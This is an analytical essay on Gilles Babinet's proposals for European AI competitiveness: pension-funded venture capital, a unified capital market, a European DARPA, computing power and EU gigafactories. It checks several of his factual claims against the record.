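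In late October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The hospital in Lille could run it instead of Kimi, and would depend on a company in Paris for the next version. The hospital would probably still need Nvidia's chips. Mistral can be useful in this way without overtaking OpenAI, as long as its models are good enough for the job and it can afford to keep publishing them.

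## The capital, common market and computing power he asks for

Babinet told the Assemblée nationale in June 2025 that AI might give European companies a way in, but that Europe would first need more capital and a home market as unified as the American one.

Babinet said that investments had grown from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions. By his account, about a thousand American venture capital funds had closed in 2024, and funds big enough to back a project like OpenAI were replacing them. He said that if Europe wanted to rival the United States, it would have to consider funded pensions and unify its financial markets.

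In a column for *Les Echos* on 13 May 2024, since reprinted by the French local government training body CNFPT, Babinet wrote that France invests five to six times less in AI per inhabitant than the United States, or about thirty times less in total. The Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Our AI* (2024), a report to the French government by a group that included Babinet, puts the total at twenty times less.

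### From a pension contribution to a start-up

French pensions are mostly pay-as-you-go. Contributions from workers and employers go almost immediately to current pensioners, so they can't be invested. In a funded system, pension funds invest contributions for decades, mostly in shares and bonds. A few percent may go to venture capital funds, which buy stakes in start-ups and typically lock up the money for about ten years. If a start-up does well and lists on the stock exchange, pension funds can also buy its shares, which lets early investors sell without finding an American buyer.

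Institut Choiseul's *Quelle place pour l'Europe dans la course à l'IA ?* (2024), which followed a panel discussion with Babinet and four others, lists the small role of big institutional investors among the causes of Europe's lag in AI. These investors account for 14% of the venture capital market in Europe and 35% in the United States. The paper also notes that American companies often buy successful European start-ups, as Google bought DeepMind. But DeepMind was British, and it was sold even though Britain has had large pension funds for decades. Britain did attract $18.2 billion of private investment in AI between 2013 and 2022, against $6.6 billion for France, so pension funds may help, but London's financial industry and universities could explain the difference just as well.

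Pension money would also arrive slowly. If France put 1% of its wages, roughly €10 billion a year, into a new fund, and the fund put 5% of that into venture capital, start-ups would share €500 million a year, a sixth of what Mistral raised in one round in September 2026.

The main French objection to funded pensions is the cost of the transition. Workers would have to keep paying for today's pensioners while saving for their own retirement, and France already spends about 14% of its national income on pensions. Savers would also risk a market crash just before they retire, and people on low wages would have little to save. The change would be bigger than the 2023 rise in the pension age to 64, which brought months of strikes.

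Another objection, which bears directly on sovereignty, is that a pension fund owes its members a good return, so it will buy American technology shares if it expects them to do best. Dutch pension funds hold assets worth more than a year of Dutch national income and invest a lot of them in the United States. Babinet mentioned funded pensions in a single sentence in June 2025 and didn't discuss any of this.

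The Artificial Intelligence Commission suggested the easier route of changing the tax incentives on life insurance, where French households already keep about €2 trillion. It also proposed a €10 billion fund of private and public money that would start sooner. Its report represents a "majority consensus" of its members, so Babinet may not have backed every measure.

Unifying capital markets is the less controversial half of his demand, but Europe has been trying to do it for over a decade. An investor in Paris who puts money into a company in Tallinn faces a different supervisor and a different insolvency law, which determines who gets paid if the company fails. Kempf, in *L'union des marchés de capitaux*, traces the project to 2014 and asks whether its latest relaunch will achieve anything. Banque de France (2026) is more hopeful about the new version, the Savings and Investments Union,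 because it includes concrete proposals on central supervision, retail investment and insolvency.

### Doctolib and the American market

Babinet used Doctolib, a French company for booking medical appointments, as an example of a divided market. He told the Assemblée nationale that after it had won a significant share of the French market, it had to start from zero in Germany and then in every other country. An American start-up begins with a market six times larger, with 320 million consumers under one set of rules. He said Al Gore had barred American states from legislating on the internet since 1993.

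No such ban exists. The nearest thing from 1993 is a clause in that year's budget act that stopped states from regulating mobile phone companies' prices. Gore, as vice-president, cast the tie-breaking vote that passed the act in the Senate. Congress later overrode state laws on some internet questions, such as taxes on internet access and platforms' liability for what users post, but it left much to the states.

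American states have used their freedom to regulate technology. An Illinois law has restricted the use of biometric data since 2008, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under it. California passed a general privacy law in 2018, and about twenty states have followed. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Less than two weeks before Babinet spoke, the House of Representatives had voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have been unnecessary if they were already barred from doing so. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

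In his 2024 column, Babinet blamed the disappointing returns of American green technology funds partly on the federal government's inability to get the states to adopt common standards.

His "six times" is also inaccurate. France has about 68 million people, so 320 million is 4.7 times as many. But he understated the economic difference, since the American economy is about nine times the size of the French one.

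Doctolib doesn't illustrate the problem very well either. The EU treaties leave health care to national governments, so even with a common internet law, the company would still have to adapt to German insurers and German doctors' software. Its American counterpart, Zocdoc, started in New York and expanded city by city, in a country where each state licenses its own doctors. A booking service is useful only where local doctors have joined it, so the company has to recruit them in each place under any legal system.

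The EU is arguably more unified than the United States on internet law. Its main rules on data protection, platforms and AI apply directly in every member state, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not impose its own general obligations on platforms based in Ireland. The remaining barriers to a common market are mostly in tax, employment law, professional rules and language.

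The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that those barriers work like a tariff of about 44% on goods traded between EU countries and about 110% on services. Economists infer such figures from the gap between expected and actual trade, so the figures include the effects of habits and language as well as laws that Brussels could change. Babinet's conclusion is therefore stronger than the evidence he gives for it. António Campinos, president of the European Patent Office, holds a similar view. He says in Euronews' *Europe peut encore gagner la course technologique en achevant le marché intérieur* (2026) that Europe has "more or less lost" the AI race but can remain a key player if it removes the barriers in the single market.

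Babinet added that the countries that succeed on the internet either look for all their customers abroad, like Israel, or have a large enough market at home, like China. France may fall between the two, with enough customers to keep a founder focused on the home market for years but too few to produce a very large company.

### A European DARPA and the problem of unanimity

Babinet's proposals in 2021 relied more on public institutions. He told the Assemblée nationale that Europe should copy the way DARPA turns research into applications. DARPA hires specialists for a few years, gives them money to pay outside teams and lets them drop projects that aren't working. Mario Draghi made a similar proposal in his 2024 report. A European copy would lack one of DARPA's advantages, a parent department (the Pentagon) that buys equipment for a single very large military. The European defence capability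 Babinet called for at the same hearing might have become such a customer, but he didn't connect the two proposals.

He also wanted the EU to spend a large part of its recovery plan on the Erasmus student exchange programme and to move towards a "digital Erasmus". He expected this to strengthen people's sense of being European as well as their skills. Keeping skilled people may be harder than training them. Institut Choiseul counted nine people born in the EU among the hundred on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential in AI, but only two of the hundred worked in the EU.

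All this needs money. Babinet complained that European investment budgets require unanimity, but he didn't say how to get round it. The EU has since found one way, at least for defence. In May 2025 governments adopted SAFE, a programme of up to €150 billion in loans for buying arms, under an emergency clause in the EU treaties that needs only a qualified majority. Banque de France presents SAFE as building on the EU's earlier joint borrowing. The programme lends to states, which must repay the money, so it would be less suitable for an agency that gives research grants.

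### Computing power and electricity

When Babinet set out his conditions in June 2025, he gave no figure for computing power and did not mention data centres or electricity. The 2021 hearing and the 2024 column contain no figure either. The closest thing to a costed demand with his name on it is the Artificial Intelligence Commission's plan to spend €5 billion of French public money a year for five years, which would also cover training and public services.

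The commission proposed that European countries place a joint order for private computing power. The state would guarantee demand for new French data centres, making it easier for their builders to borrow. Companies would get a tax credit for renting computing power for research, provided the data centre was in France. Because the condition doesn't cover ownership, an American company's data centre near Paris would apparently qualify.

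Babinet's own writing from that spring suggests less need for computing power. In his column, he argued that France should specialise in AI for the environment, the subject of his book *Green IA*, as he had argued for Europe at the Sciences Po seminar. He put the chance of creating a French leader in general-purpose AI platforms at very low or nil, and called it a mistake to copy American search engines or OpenAI's services. France already has world leaders in water, waste and electricity, such as Veolia, EDF and Schneider, which could use AI. An AI system that helps a water company find leaks does not need a budget like OpenAI's. A year later he told deputies that Europe needed capital on OpenAI's scale, without explaining how this fit with his earlier position.

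Babinet supports nuclear power and joined the board of Voices of Nuclear, a campaign group. He told Gordon in an interview, *Connecting the dots with Gilles Babinet*, that he had liked the idea of a smart grid running on wind and solar power, but had concluded that storage was still too limited to replace reactors. He also talked about using AI to help maintain reactors, but did not discuss using reactors to power AI.

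Nuclear electricity has since become one of France's main attractions for data centre builders. Autorité de la concurrence (2025), the French competition authority, wants all companies to have fair access to it and to suitable sites. The Shift Project (2025), a French think tank on energy and climate, objects to the digital sector's growth itself, which it calls unsustainable. Low-carbon electricity only partly addresses this objection, because chips and buildings also have a footprint, and electricity used by data centres is not available for heating or transport. Babinet's teaching takes some account of this view, as HEC Paris says his course covers degrowth and argues that changes in use and technology can work together.

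### European plans and American budgets

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission presented a "technological sovereignty package", which still needs the agreement of the Parliament and the national governments. Buhler welcomes it as a way to protect Europe's sovereignty, but doubts that Europe can reach the Commission's earlier goal of becoming an "AI continent". The package is closer to Babinet's aims than to the means he proposes, since pensions depend on national governments.

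The Commission's main investment in compute is the AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI models. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou write in *The AI Gigafactory* (2026) that the Commission announced five in February 2025, with €20 billion of public and private money. A third of the money was public, according to CEPS's *The EU's (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025). By November 2026 the Commission planned seven for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

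| Plan | Sum | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| French AI plan (Artificial Intelligence Commission, proposed in 2024) | €5 billion a year for five years | Public |
| Smaller EU "AI factories" (CEPS) | €10 billion | EU and host countries |
| Seven EU gigafactories | About €30 billion | Public and private |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, infrastructure in 2026 (Buhler) | About $720 billion in one year | Private |

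The four American companies spend as much as the whole gigafactory budget in less than three weeks. If Mensch is right that a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion over five years, all seven sites together would have less than one gigawatt. Europe had about 4% of the world's AI computing power in early 2025, according to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025). Even a large European pension fund would not close this gap, but Europe doesn't need to match the American total if it wants only a few good companies.

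Private investors have promised far more than Brussels. Institut Montaigne counts €109 billion announced for France alone around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, but warns that data centres are only one link in a chain that runs from chips to applications.

### Objections to the race for size

Some critics think Europe is pursuing the wrong goal. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou subtitle their article "how the EU learned to stop worrying and love the hyperscaler". In a talk summarised by Caisse des Dépôts, a speaker argues that it is risky for Europe to rely only on bigger language models, because they are good at knowledge that people have put into words but less suited to understanding the physical world. That strategy looks less risky now because the largest models have kept improving quickly. Babinet would probably agree with the critics about copying, given his 2024 column. His demand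 for tens of billions is harder to defend against them, unless the money is for new consumer services rather than rivals to OpenAI's models.

Other critics ask who will use and profit from the data centres. The largest French project, at Fouju, south-east of Paris, would have 1.4 gigawatts of power and cost between €8 billion and €50 billion. The Transition Institute 1.5 (2026) notes that the project's promoters invoke industrial sovereignty, although the consortium includes Nvidia, alongside Mistral and the French public investment bank. If American companies rented most of the space, Europe would mainly be supplying land and electricity. The French government also wants the gigafactories to test and scale up European technology instead of mainly raising demand for Nvidia's hardware, according to Digital Watch's *France pushes EU AI gigafactories to support European technology*. One bid,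 whose members include EDF, Orange and Capgemini, is French-controlled but will probably need Nvidia's chips as well.

Babinet did not address this objection at either hearing. He said in 2021 that everyone should be able to use the hyperscalers' tools, so he may care less than these critics about who owns the building.

Another argument is that Europe's companies need customers more than subsidies. A five-year contract with a ministry gives a supplier income it can borrow against and a reference to show other buyers, whereas a subsidy for a data centre is paid only once. The mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani made this argument in his 2018 report on AI, part of which the CNFPT also reprints. He put French public purchasing at nearly €70 billion a year and wanted more of it to support European industry. Only a fraction of that money goes on digital technology.

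The joint order and the guarantee of use in the Artificial Intelligence Commission's report follow the same logic, so Babinet has at least put his name to a version of it, though he left procurement out of his two conditions in 2025. Legal limits would also apply to a preference for European suppliers, because the EU has opened many public contracts to American bidders under World Trade Organization rules. Such a preference could also leave hospitals and schools having to use a worse product.
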